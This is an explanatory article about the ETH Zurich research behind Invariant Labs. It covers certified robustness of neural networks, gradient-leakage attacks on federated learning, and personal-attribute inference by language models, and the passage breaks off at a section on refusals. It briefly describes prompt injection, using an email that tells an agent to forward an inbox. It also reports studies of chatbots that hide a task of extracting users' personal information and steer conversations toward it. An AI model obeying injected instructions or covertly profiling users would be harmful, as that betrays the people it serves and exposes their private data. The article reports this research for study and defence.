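# The research behind Invariant Labs: robustness proofs, federated learning attacks and privacy inference by language models

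## Who founded Invariant Labs, and what ideas does their research rest on?

Invariant Labs was a Swiss company that built security tools for AI agents, which are language models that can operate tools such as email or a code runner. The company began in 2024 as a spin-off of ETH Zurich, a public research university, and the cybersecurity company Snyk bought it in June 2025. Several of its founders came from one ETH research group, where they had studied how to prove that small changes to an input cannot alter a neural network's answer, how to recover private data from the messages that devices send when they train a model together, and what a language model can work out about people from their writing.

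### The laboratory

Martin Vechev, a professor of computer science, leads the group, which is called the Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems Lab (SRI Lab). He came to ETH after four years at IBM's Watson research centre in New York. His work combines artificial intelligence and programming languages, according to *Prof. Martin Vechev*, a short biography from Green Transition.

The SRI Lab worked on programming languages before it worked on neural networks. Its news archive goes back to about 2012, and the early entries are mostly about program analysis, which establishes what a program can do without running it on every possible input, and program synthesis, which generates code automatically. The group taught a graduate course on program analysis and later released tools that verify contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. Proofs about neural networks first appear in the archive in 2018,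 with a paper on certifying the safety and robustness of deep learning. Soon after, the group released ERAN, an analyser that checks the robustness of neural networks.

The SRI Lab counts six spin-offs. Larger firms have bought three of them, and Snyk bought two of those. Its first purchase was DeepCode, whose software looks for flaws in source code. Veselin Raychev, a doctoral graduate of the lab and co-founder of DeepCode, became head of AI at Snyk, so Snyk knew this group before Invariant Labs existed.

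### Founders and dates

Marc Fischer was chief executive of Invariant Labs and Luca Beurer-Kellner was its chief technology officer. The company listed two ETH professors as advisors, Vechev and Florian Tramèr. Tramèr earned his doctorate at Stanford and leads ETH's SPY Lab, which is separate from the SRI Lab and studies how machine learning systems behave under attack.

Sources differ slightly on who founded Invariant Labs. The sale announcement from Snyk (2025) calls Fischer a co-founder and describes the company as led by Fischer, Beurer-Kellner, Vechev and Tramèr. Parsers VC's *Invariant Labs*, an entry in a database of start-ups, includes a news summary that credits the founding to the two professors "and three of their graduates", whom it does not name. The most likely candidates are Fischer, Beurer-Kellner and Mislav Balunović, but an aggregator's summary is weak evidence, and the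 company's own team page listed the professors only as advisors.

On 25 July 2024, before it became an official ETH spin-off, Invariant Labs published *Agents with Formal Security Guarantees* (2024), a blog post about a research paper on securing agents. Fischer (2024) announced the spin-off status on 12 August in *ETH Spin-Off*, and wrote that the company "builds on the research of the founding team at ETH Zurich". Snyk announced its purchase of the company on 24 June 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Snyk acquires Invariant Labs to expand AI agent security capabilities* (2025) reported the same day that the price was not public.

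Balunović's role is less clear because the records disagree. He took his doctorate under Vechev, and the SRI Lab lists him among its alumni as "Co-founder and CTO at Invariant Labs". *AI Agents with Formal Security Guarantees* (Balunović, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind the July 2024 blog post, supports a senior role because it gives Invariant Labs as his only affiliation and his company address as the contact for the work. Yet Invariant Labs' team page from September 2024 omits him and names Beurer-Kellner as chief technology officer. A September 2025 copy of the page and Snyk's list of the company's leaders also omit him. The alumni entry is undated, so it may preserve a title that he held only at the start. None of these records gives a date or a reason for the change.

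Balunović writes only that he "spent time in industry working on securing AI agents at a startup", without naming it. As of March 2026, he described himself as a researcher at ETH Zurich and INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia that Vechev founded. INSAIT lists him as a research scientist who works on AI for mathematics. He created MathArena, a benchmark that tests language models on recent mathematics competitions. He still lists formal guarantees for AI agents among his interests and cites the July 2024 paper as his first work on them.

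### Adversarial examples, and why testing falls short

The oldest of the three research lines starts from a weakness of image classifiers, which are neural networks that compute a score for each possible label and pick the highest-scoring one. Adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly on purpose, make the network pick the wrong label. To a person, the changed photograph usually looks the same as the original.

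Researchers limit how much an image may change with a number called the perturbation radius, written ε. In the most common setting, an attacker may change every pixel at once, each by at most ε. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a radius of 8/255 lets each colour value move by up to eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. A network is robust around an image at a given radius if it gives the same correct label to every image within that radius.

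Researchers can test for this by attacking the network. A standard attack, projected gradient descent, starts from a random point within the allowed range and repeatedly changes the input slightly in the direction that most increases the network's error. Whenever a change takes the input outside the range, the attack moves it back to the edge. If the attack finds an adversarial example, the network is not robust within that range. If it finds none, that is only weak evidence of robustness, because the attack has checked a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, holds 3,072 colour values. At radius 8/255, each can take up to 17 whole-number values, so the range contains up to about 10^3,780 pictures.

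The worry proved justified. Many early defences looked strong until attackers adapted to them, according to *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of training methods by Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025). One of the two studies they cite for this is a 2020 paper by Tramèr and colleagues, written well before he advised Invariant Labs.

A proof has to cover every picture within the radius. For each wrong label, a verifier (a program that looks for such proofs) computes an upper limit on how far that label's score could exceed the correct label's score on any of these pictures. If that limit is below zero for every wrong label, no adversarial example exists within the radius. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and for which a proof shows that no allowed change alters the answer.

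A network can perform very well in tests even when a verifier cannot prove it robust. Mao and colleagues trained a network to resist attacks on handwritten digits at a radius of 0.3. Under strong attack, it classified 93.83 percent of the test images correctly, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within its limit of 1,000 seconds each. Most of those images may well be safe, since the verifier ran out of time and did not find counterexamples, but their safety had not been proved.

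### Interval bounds by hand

The lab's proofs use abstract interpretation, a method of program analysis that runs a program on a description of a whole set of values instead of on one value at a time. Each step of the program has a matching rule for updating the description, and the new description must include every value the real step could produce. A neural network is also a program, with a very regular structure of additions, multiplications by fixed weights, and a simple function between layers. In many networks that function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

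The simplest description is an interval, a lower and an upper bound for each number in the network. Pushing intervals through the layers is called interval bound propagation. It needs few rules:

- To add two intervals, add the lower bounds and add the upper bounds: [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d].
- To negate an interval, flip it: −[a, b] = [−b, −a]. Subtraction is negation followed by addition.
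- To apply ReLU, apply it to both ends.

Mao and colleagues give a toy network, y = 2 − ReLU(x1 + x2), where both inputs can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The sum x1 + x2 lies in [−1, 1] + [−1, 1] = [−2, 2]. ReLU turns that into [0, 2], and subtracting from 2 gives 2 − [0, 2] = [0, 2]. This proves that y is non-negative for all of the infinitely many allowed inputs. The bounds are exact, because y equals 0 when both inputs are 1, and it equals 2 whenever the inputs sum to zero or less.

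(If y were the lead of the correct label over a wrong one, this would not quite certify the network, because a lead of 0 is a tie. With 2.1 in place of 2, the same steps would give a lead of at least 0.1, and the proof would go through.)

A real layer works the same way with more numbers. The usual shortcut, which *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) sets out, stores each interval as a centre μ and a radius r. After a layer with weights W and constants b, the new centre is Wμ + b and the new radius is |W|r, where |W| is W with all its minus signs removed. In the toy network the weights are (1, 1), the centres are 0 and the radii are 1, so the sum has centre 0 and radius 2, which is [−2, 2] again. This takes roughly as much computation as running the network twice, which helps to explain why interval bounds were still, as of June 2026, at the core of all the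 recent leading methods for training networks that a verifier can certify.

### Soundness and false alarms

If y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1, then y is always 0. The interval rules give the wider range [−1, 1], because ReLU turns [−1, 1] into [0, 1], and [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [0, 1] + [−1, 0] = [−1, 1].

The error arose in the subtraction. Both terms come from the same x, so they always match, but an interval contains only the smallest and largest values each term can take. The calculation therefore has to allow for the first term being 0 while the second is 1, which never happens. The resulting range can be much too wide. *ReluDiff* (2020), which presents a method for comparing two similar networks, gives the example of 2.1x − 2x for x between −1 and 1. The true range is [−0.1, 0.1], but interval arithmetic gives [−4.1, 4.1], which is 41 times as wide.

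The interval [−1, 1] is loose but correct, because it contains the true value, 0. The method is sound, meaning that its bounds always contain every value the network can produce. Each rule is sound, so applying the rules in sequence gives sound bounds for the whole network. A sound verifier therefore never certifies a network that has an adversarial example within the radius, but it can fail to certify one that has none. For example, y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always 0, so it stays above −0.5, but the interval method can't prove this and raises a false alarm, because its lower bound is −1.

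So when a proof fails, either the network really has an adversarial example or the bounds were too loose. Telling which requires a more precise method. Interval bounds are the crudest kind of convex relaxation, a simple shape that contains every value a network layer could take and usually some it could not. Tighter shapes keep some of the links between values and raise fewer false alarms, but they take more computation. Complete methods compute exact bounds and raise no false alarms if they finish. The best current verifiers combine convex relaxations with complete methods, but the computation they need still grows exponentially with the size of the network.

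Another way to reduce false alarms is to change the network instead of the verifier. The number 0 and the expression ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) are the same function, but only the second makes interval analysis imprecise. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) gives a less trivial example of two networks that compute the same function, which falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Interval analysis gives an output range of [0, 1.5] for the first network and [0, 1], which is exact, for the second. How often false alarms occur therefore depends on how a network computes a function as well as on the function itself.

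Baader and colleagues then prove that a well-behaved version always exists. For any continuous function on a closed, bounded region, and any margin of error, some ReLU network both approximates the function and has interval bounds within that margin of the true range. The theorem supplies no method for training such a network and leaves open how big it would have to be. It does show that interval bounds are not inherently too crude to certify an accurate network, so if training fails to find one, either the network was too small or the training procedure missed it.

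### Terms from the privacy and agent research

Federated learning trains one model across many devices, which keep their data and send model updates to a server. Hospitals could train a shared model this way without handing over patient records. The update is often a gradient, a list with one number for each weight in the model. Each number describes how fast the model's error would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. A device computes its gradient from its own data, so the gradient contains information about that data. Recovering private training data from these updates is called gradient leakage.

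Language models raise two privacy problems, memorization and attribute inference. In memorization, a model repeats text from its training data, such as a phone number from an old web page. In attribute inference, it works out a personal fact, such as age or location, from text that does not state it. For example, a model can infer that someone who mentions a tenth high-school reunion is probably about 28, even if that person appears nowhere in its training data. Removing personal information from the training data helps prevent memorization but does little to prevent inference, which the lab studied in 2023.

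The text an AI agent reads can also change what it does. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in that text to make the agent act for them. For example, an email might tell the agent to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. A chatbot that followed this instruction could only write a bad reply, but an agent with access to the mail account can send the messages.

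## What did the work on robustness proofs and federated learning show?

### COLT: training on the verifier's false alarms

In 2020 researchers had two main ways to train a network against adversarial examples. Adversarial training attacks the network during training and corrects its mistakes on the attacked images. The resulting networks are accurate and hard to fool, but a verifier can rarely prove that they are robust. Certified training reduces the worst error that the verifier's bounds allow, which makes proofs possible but lowers accuracy. *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* (Balunović and Vechev, 2020) combined the two in a method called COLT, short for convex layerwise adversarial training.

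COLT attacks the verifier's description of the network as well as the network itself. In the earlier example, y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) with x between −1 and 1, interval bounds allow the impossible pair 0 and 1, which makes y equal −1. No value of x produces that pair, so ordinary adversarial training, which only changes x, never corrects for it. COLT searches the whole shape the verifier uses, including points that no real input can reach.

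Training goes through the network one layer at a time:

1. Attack the input image within the allowed radius, and train the whole network on the result.
2. Freeze the first layer, and compute a convex relaxation that contains everything this layer can output for images within the radius.
3. Search inside that relaxation for the point that most increases the network's error.
4. Train the later layers to give the correct label at that point.
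5. Freeze the next layer and repeat.

In the example, the later layer is the subtraction. Suppose training shrinks its weights from 1 and −1 to 0.4 and −0.4. Then y is still always 0, but its lower bound rises from −1 to −0.4, which is enough to prove that y stays above −0.5.

COLT uses a tighter relaxation than intervals. According to Mao and colleagues, it is DeepZ, an earlier method from the SRI Lab that encloses each ReLU between two parallel sloping lines. For x between −1 and 1, these lines are x/2 and x/2 + 1/2. The x/2 parts cancel in the subtraction, so y lies in [−1/2, 1/2], a range half as wide as the interval result.

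On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, COLT reached 60.5 percent certified accuracy and 78.4 percent ordinary accuracy. The best concurrent method reached 54.0 and 71.5 percent, so COLT improved on both, although certified training usually trades one for the other. But certifying all 10,000 test images can take several days, according to the code page from ETH Zurich (2020).

### DeepG: proofs about rotation

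A limit on how much each pixel may change describes rotation poorly. Turning a handwritten digit by a few degrees can switch pixels at its edge from black to white, though a person would hardly notice. A limit loose enough to allow this would also let an attacker erase the digit.

*Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) presented DeepG, which handles rotation, scaling, shifting and shearing, alone or combined. For each pixel, DeepG finds an upper and a lower straight line that bound the pixel's brightness at every allowed angle. The paper's example follows one pixel as the angle φ goes from 0 to π/4 radians (45 degrees). DeepG samples five angles and considers lines that stay at or below the brightness at all five. The line with the smallest average gap is 1.07 − 0.90φ.

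That line is not yet a sound bound, because at φ = 0 it gives 1.07 and brightness cannot exceed 1. DeepG therefore works out how far the line could overshoot anywhere in the range, using a limit on how fast the brightness can change with the angle. Here the overshoot is at most 0.10, so DeepG lowers the line to 0.97 − 0.90φ, which is sound. It finds the upper line in the same way and passes both to an ordinary verifier.

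DeepG bounds the whole rotation at once, while an earlier method pushed intervals through each step of the rotation and lost precision every time. On handwritten digits rotated by up to 30 degrees either way, DeepG certified 87.8 percent of images, compared with 7.1 percent for the interval method. For shifts of up to two pixels in each direction, DeepG certified 77.0 percent and the interval method certified none. Each test started from only 100 images, and the percentages leave out images that the network already got wrong. The 77.0 percent came from a network whose training included both shifted and attacked images. On a network with ordinary training, DeepG certified only 12.0 percent of images for the same shifts.

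The meta-review from NeurIPS (2019), which published the work, called it "apparently the first paper" to verify non-trivial combinations of such changes. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, build on it in *Certified geometric robustness*, aiming to verify networks that detect runways during landing. Their Super-DeepG keeps DeepG's mathematics but replaces its slow searches with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once.

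Both systems certified 98 percent of digit images against rotations of up to 30 degrees, but Super-DeepG was 526 times faster, taking 0.40 seconds per image compared with 210.72 for DeepG. Part of the speed-up comes from hardware, since DeepG ran on an ordinary processor. Super-DeepG also works on TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs that DeepG could not handle, and certified 18 percent of its test images against rotations of up to 5 degrees. So far Super-DeepG covers only classification. Runway detection also requires a network to locate the object, and Cohen and colleagues leave that as the next step.

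### Why tighter bounds trained worse networks

Several groups had noticed that tighter relaxations make training worse, although they certify more images on a finished network. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same network on handwritten digits with different relaxations and measured certified accuracy at radius 0.3. They scored each relaxation's tightness based on how many images it certified on one fixed, ordinarily trained network over a range of radii.

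| Relaxation used in training | Tightness (higher is tighter) | Certified accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval bounds | 0.73 | 86.8 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7 |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2 |

The comparison with hBox is especially puzzling because hBox is provably tighter than interval bounds on every network. It certifies every image that intervals certify, so the best possible network for hBox must score at least as high as the best one for intervals. Training with hBox still gave a worse result, so the problem must be in the search for good weights.

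Training changes a network's weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss, which measures the network's error. This works badly if the loss can jump, because the slope just before a jump doesn't reflect it. CROWN, for example, uses one of two lower bounds for ReLU(x) when x can be negative or positive. If the range of x reaches at least as far below zero as above it, the bound is 0, and otherwise the bound is x. With x between −1 and 1, the bound is 0. If a tiny change in the weights moves the upper end of the range to 1.01, the bound becomes x, and its value at x = −1 drops from 0 to −1.

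Jovanović and colleagues found such discontinuities in CROWN, CROWN-IBP (R) and hBox. DeepZ has a different problem, which they call sensitivity, meaning its bounds respond to changes in the weights in a complicated, non-linear way. Interval bounds have neither problem. The group also tried to repair the tighter relaxations, but fixing one property often damaged another. Earlier, COLT had tried to avoid the same difficulty by training on points inside the relaxation instead of directly on its bounds.

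### Certified training since COLT

Most later progress came from combining adversarial training with interval bounds. Marc Fischer, later chief executive of Invariant Labs, developed one such method, SABR (2022), with Vechev and two colleagues. It uses an adversarial attack to find a harmful point within the allowed range around an image, then computes interval bounds only for a small box around that point. The bounds used in training therefore don't cover the full range, but a verifier still checks the finished network over all of it.

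Mao and colleagues retrained the main methods under equal conditions in 2025. MTL-IBP, which adds an adversarial loss and an interval loss in fixed proportions, had the best certified accuracy on COLT's task, at 64.41 percent. With ordinary training, the same network classifies 91.27 percent of the images correctly, but without a proof of robustness. Some of the apparent progress since the early interval methods came from better tuning. On digits at radius 0.3, the best newer methods beat plain interval training by 0.52 points in published results, but by only 0.15 points after retraining.

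In June 2026, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* raised the record for ReLU networks to 65.08 percent with AD-CERT. This method trains a "teacher" network to resist attacks, then trains a second network to match the teacher's scores on attacked images while keeping its own interval bounds tight. CC-DIST, a related method that copies the teacher's internal features, has higher ordinary accuracy but slightly lower certified accuracy.

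| Training method, CIFAR-10 at 2/255 | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 91.27 | none reported | Mao and colleagues |
| Interval bounds alone | 67.49 | 55.99 | Mao and colleagues |
| COLT | 78.4 | 60.5 | Balunović and Vechev |
| SABR | 77.86 | 63.61 | Mao and colleagues |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 | Mao and colleagues |
| CC-DIST | 81.55 | 64.60 | *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* |
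| AD-CERT | 79.21 | 65.08 | *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* |

Six years of later work improved on COLT's certified accuracy by fewer than five points, and AD-CERT still loses about 12 points of ordinary accuracy. Larger changes to the input are much harder to certify. At radius 8/255, AD-CERT reaches a certified accuracy of 35.84 percent. The best result in the same comparison is 40.39 percent, from a specialised network that does not use ReLU.

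Differences of a few points may also be partly luck. For *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten networks to recognize handwritten digits. The networks differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. Their ordinary accuracy was almost the same, but their certified accuracy at radius 0.007 averaged 54.3 percent with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. On pictures of frost on Mars, the largest standard deviation was 11.8 points. Le and Cao list eleven published improvements reported without confidence intervals, including COLT's 6.5-point gain, and all are smaller than this spread.

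I'm wary of applying that comparison to COLT directly.

The ten networks had ordinary training. The spread could be much smaller among networks like COLT's, because certified training is meant to make bounds behave predictably, but Le and Cao did not measure that spread.

### The best possible attack on a gradient

The lab's work on federated learning focused on attacks. The attacker is usually the server, which follows the rules but tries to reconstruct private data from the gradients it receives. By 2021 researchers had published several such attacks, along with defenses that stopped them. In *Bayesian Framework for Gradient Leakage*, Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) worked out the best possible attack, so that researchers could test defenses against more than the known attacks.

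Suppose a device computes a gradient from a private picture x, adds some noise for protection, and sends the result g. The attacker knows the network and the kind of noise. Let p(x) be the probability of picture x before the attacker sees anything, and p(g|x) the probability that the device would send g if its picture were x. If only an exact match counts as success, the attacker should guess the picture that is most probable given g. Bayes' rule gives that probability:

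p(x|g) = p(g|x) p(x) / p(g)

The denominator is the same for every candidate picture, so it does not affect the choice. Taking logarithms does not change which candidate comes first either, and it turns the product into a sum. The best guess is therefore the x that maximizes

log p(g|x) + log p(x)

The first term measures how well a picture explains the gradient, and the second how plausible the picture was to begin with. An attacker who always makes this guess is the Bayes optimal adversary, and no attacker with the same information succeeds more often. (The full version also counts near misses, so it picks the point with the most probability in a small region around it.)

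Earlier attacks turn out to be special cases. Write ∇(x) for the gradient that picture x produces without noise. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, then

log p(g|x) = constant − ‖g − ∇(x)‖² / (2σ²)

A uniform prior treats all pictures as equally likely, so log p(x) is also constant. The attack then only has to minimise ‖g − ∇(x)‖, which means finding the picture whose gradient is closest to the one the device sent. This is DLG, or Deep Leakage from Gradients, which Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han published in 2019. A uniform prior is unrealistic, because most arrangements of pixels look like static. Later attacks did better partly by favouring pictures whose neighbouring pixels are similar.

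An attacker who knows what noise a defense adds to gradients can recover much more accurate pictures. In one test on CIFAR-10, the defense set a random half of the gradient's entries to zero and added Gaussian noise. Balunović and colleagues scored the recovered pictures by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), where ten more points mean a tenfold smaller squared error. On an untrained network, an approximation of the optimal attack scored 20.73, while an attack that only minimized the distance between gradients scored 16.60. With Gaussian noise alone, the two attacks are equivalent, and they scored 21.86 and 21.81.

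### Three defenses that failed early in training

The group then tested three defenses that, according to their designers' tests, withstood known attacks. Soteria alters the gradient of one layer, ATS trains on heavily modified copies of the pictures, and PRECODE adds a random step inside the network. Balunović and colleagues adapted an attack to each defense and tried to recover CIFAR-10 pictures one at a time.

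PRECODE failed completely. The recovered pictures had a PSNR above 150 in every experiment, which amounts to an exact copy. PRECODE had no public code, so the group tested its own version. The group followed Soteria for the first ten passes through the data and ATS for the first 1,000 training steps. Both leaked almost perfect pictures at the start and less as training went on. After the tenth training step, the pictures recovered under all three defenses looked very close to the originals.

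Timing matters because a network with random starting weights produces gradients that are easier to invert. A defense that works only later in training doesn't protect the information a device revealed in the first rounds. Balunović and colleagues therefore recommended testing defenses throughout training. The failures resemble those of early defenses against adversarial examples, which also worked until someone designed an attack for them.

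The established defense is differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can change the probability of any result. DP-SGD, its usual form for neural networks, shortens any gradient that exceeds a set length and then adds Gaussian noise. The length limit caps one person's influence, and the noise hides what is left. Whatever the attack, seeing the result can shift an attacker's odds between two possible records only by a limited factor, except with a small probability that the designer chooses. Of the defenses that Balunović and colleagues reviewed, only this one had a substantial theoretical guarantee.

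The noise that hides personal data also makes the network less accurate, because it hides some of what the network needs to learn. Adding less noise improves accuracy but weakens the privacy guarantee. The group left open how to build a defense that keeps both accuracy and protection throughout training.

### Text and tables

The SRI Lab's attack on text, *LAMP* (2022), shows how much a good prior can help. An earlier attack, TAG, could recover many of the words in a sentence but often put them in the wrong order. LAMP alternates between matching the gradient and rearranging the words, and it uses the language model GPT-2 to score how much each arrangement resembles real text. GPT-2 in effect supplies the prior, log p(x). This made the recovered text significantly more accurate than TAG's.

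Hospitals and banks mostly hold tables, whose rows mix numbers, such as age, with categories, such as occupation. A wrong reconstruction of a row can also look as plausible as a correct one. *TabLeak* (2022), by Dimitrov, Vechev and colleagues, handles the categories by letting them take in-between values during the search. It also combines many reconstructions and uses how much they disagree to estimate which entries are reliable. The attack recovered large parts of the private data with over 90 percent accuracy even when each update mixed 128 records, a setting that researchers had thought safe.

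### How realistic are these attacks?

Recent work on images is more reassuring. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), Valadi, Beerens and colleagues tested whether a server that follows the rules could reconstruct images from the updates of modern networks. They concluded that this "appears improbable" in modern, performance-optimized configurations, even when an update comes from a single picture. Several of them work at Scaleout Systems, which sells federated learning software, but they strengthened the attack before drawing that conclusion.

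Small design choices made a large difference to what a network leaked. Two versions of the same 18-layer network differed only in the order of operations inside each block, but only one leaked recognisable pictures. Three object detectors resisted the attacks in normal training. One of them, YOLOv8-nano, leaked faint structure when the devices used a mode meant for running a finished network, which people don't use for training.

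To find out why attacks failed, Valadi and colleagues moved step by step from random noise towards the true picture and checked whether each step matched the gradient better than random steps of the same size. For YOLOv8-nano in normal training, a random step matched better 97 percent of the time, so an attacker starting from noise has almost no guidance towards the picture. In the unusual mode, a random step never matched better.

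These results cover only images, and they don't cover servers that tamper with the model or attackers who have learned what the private data typically looks like. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists attacks that recover large batches, combine leaks from several rounds, or extract text from language models.

Two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. Sweden's privacy regulator concluded that the shared model weights might expose sensitive information, and the project was not extended. The project used tabular data, the kind TabLeak attacked, and Valadi and colleagues say it is still an open question whether their findings on images apply to such data.

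## How much can a language model infer about a person from ordinary text?

The lab's third line of research is attribute inference. *Beyond Memorization*, by Staab, Vero, Balunović and Vechev (2023), opens with a comment from someone who always gets stuck at a nasty intersection on their commute, waiting for a hook turn. The comment names no place, but GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, inferred that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers are known for making hook turns. The paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024.

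Location, sex and date of birth together uniquely identify about half of the US population, so an attacker who infers them can look for the person's name in public records such as voter rolls.

The paper describes two attacks. In the first, the attacker collects existing text, such as forum posts or leaked chat logs, and asks an ordinary language model to guess facts about each writer. This attack needs only a prompt, whereas older profiling software needed many labeled examples for each attribute. In the second, the attacker runs a chatbot with a public task, such as giving travel advice, and a hidden task of extracting personal information. After each message, the chatbot privately records what it has learned, then picks a reply that should draw out more.

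### The Reddit test

Public datasets for this kind of work usually covered only sex and age, so the group built its own, PersonalReddit. They started from more than a billion Reddit posts written between 2012 and early 2016 and kept about 50 million comments from 381 forums likely to reveal personal details. They then randomly selected 520 of the users who wrote those comments, with 5,814 comments in total.

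The authors read the profiles themselves, to avoid passing personal data to contractors, and labeled up to eight attributes for each user. They rated each label from 1 to 5 for certainty and for how hard the fact was to extract. They could see which forum each comment came from, and for the hardest cases they could use a search engine. They produced 1,184 labels, and the study used the 1,066 with a certainty of at least 3.

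Nine models then read the comments, without the forum names, and made three guesses for each attribute. GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was right for 85.5 percent of the labels, and one of its three guesses was right for 95.2 percent. (An exact age counted as right if it was within five years of the label.)

| Attribute | Usable labels | GPT-4's first guess right (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sex | 279 | 97.8 |
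| Location | 232 | 86.2 |
| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5 |
| Age | 120 | 78.3 |
| Education | 115 | 67.8 |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6 |
| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7 |
| Income | 40 | 62.5 |

Accuracy rose with model size. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, scored 51 percent, and the version with 70 billion scored 66 percent. All of these models are now several generations old, so the 2023 scores are weak evidence of the limits of today's models.

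The labeling took two people a week, or 112 hours in total. GPT-4 processed the same profiles in about 27.5 minutes for around $20. At $20 an hour, the human work would have cost roughly $2,250, so Staab and colleagues estimate that the model was 100 times cheaper and 240 times faster. The speed figure compares one person with eight GPT-4 requests running in parallel. That comparison is reasonable for an attacker with thousands of profiles to read, but with one request at a time, GPT-4 would have been only about 30 times faster than a person.

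### How far to trust the 85.5 percent

No Reddit user confirmed any of the labels, so the score measures how often GPT-4 agreed with the paper's authors. If both gave the same wrong answer because of a stereotype, GPT-4's answer counted as correct.

To check the labels, the group labeled about a quarter of the dataset a second time. The two labelers agreed on 222 of the 246 labels that both were fairly certain of, and strongly disagreed on seven. GPT-4's first guess was right 92.7 percent of the time on the 222 labels they agreed on. The labels are therefore consistent, but both labelers could still be wrong about some that they agreed on.

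A later dataset from the lab gives some idea of how often human labels are wrong. For *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024) invented 300 people and had language models write as them in 103 Reddit-style threads. The resulting dataset, SynthPAI, contains 7,823 comments, and each invented writer's age, job and home are known exactly. Labels that a person made from the comments matched those facts 83 percent of the time. The PersonalReddit study dropped its least certain labels, so the remaining ones may well be more accurate.

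The final version of SynthPAI keeps only labels that match the invented facts. GPT-4 scored 76 percent on it, and the 18 models tested scored about ten points lower on average than on the Reddit data but ranked in the same order. Yukhymenko and colleagues attribute much of the drop to real users sometimes stating their age or city outright, which the synthetic users were told not to do. Forty participants who tried to tell the synthetic comments from real ones were right 51.9 percent of the time, barely better than chance. But real Reddit users post more often and at much greater length, as Du, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, so a real history gives an attacker more text to draw on.

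Both datasets also test models only on facts that a person was able to infer. With eight attributes each, the 520 Reddit profiles could have 4,160 labels, but they have only about a quarter as many usable ones. The forums weren't typical either, since the group picked ones about particular cities, professions, divorce or personal finance. GPT-4's score of 85.5 percent therefore doesn't mean that it could discover most of these facts about a random Reddit user.

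About 74 percent of the labels (872 of 1,184) needed little inference, since they are in the two easiest of the five levels. At level 1, which has 311 labels, the user states the fact. In the paper's example of level 2, someone remembers watching the 1969 moon landing at the age of six, and subtraction gives a birth year of around 1963. If the writer mentions first grade instead of an age, the reader also has to know how old first-graders are, which makes it level 3. On the five attributes for which the paper gives this breakdown, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 78.2 percent at level 2 to 77.9 percent at level 3. This is the best evidence in the study that the model was doing more than finding stated facts.

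GPT-4's overall score drops from 85.5 to about 81 percent when sex is excluded. Sex is the attribute labeled most often, and it has only two options, so always guessing the more common one is right at least half the time.

The group also tested GPT-4 on tweets from PAN 2018, a competition to identify whether a man or a woman wrote a set of tweets. The dataset records the writers' actual gender and has equal numbers of men and women, so random guessing would score about 50 percent. GPT-4 got 1,715 of 1,900 right, about 90 percent. The best competition entry, which its designers had trained for the task, scored 82.21 percent. The comparison isn't exact, because the group had no access to the competition's test set and used a sample of the training set instead.

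The Reddit comments might also have been in GPT-4's training data. To test for this, the group gave the models the beginning of each of 720 longer comments and asked for the next part. The close matches were text that appears all over the internet, such as links to well-known websites and two familiar jokes. The test makes word-for-word recall an unlikely explanation for the results, but it doesn't rule out some familiarity with how a particular user writes. The group could not run it on Anthropic's Claude models.

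### Chatbots that steer the conversation

Staab and colleagues only simulated the second attack, because testing it on real people would have raised ethical problems. GPT-4 wrote both sides of each conversation. In one, the chatbot posed as someone from Toronto and asked a software engineer in Zurich about winter habits and local festivals. The engineer's replies mentioned alpine peaks, clearing snow from the driveway, and fondue at the Christmas markets.

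Over 224 conversations with 20 simulated users, the chatbot's first guesses were right 59.2 percent of the time. It got location right in 60.3 percent of cases, sex in 67.9 percent and age in 49.6 percent. The figure for sex is not very impressive, since a coin toss would be right about half the time. The simulated users were told not to reveal these facts obviously, but also to give specific answers that strongly reflected their profiles, and real people might be much vaguer or much more careless.

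Zhan and Such (2025) tested steering on real people in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, randomly assigning 502 participants to different chatbots. The chatbots built to extract personal information got significantly more of it than ordinary ones. The most effective strategies drew on the social side of privacy and kept people's sense of risk low. The trial measured what people disclosed, so it doesn't show how much a model can infer from replies that seem to disclose nothing.

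### Refusals and masking

Before publishing, the group contacted OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and gave them access to the data. They kept PersonalReddit private and released 525 synthetic examples instead.

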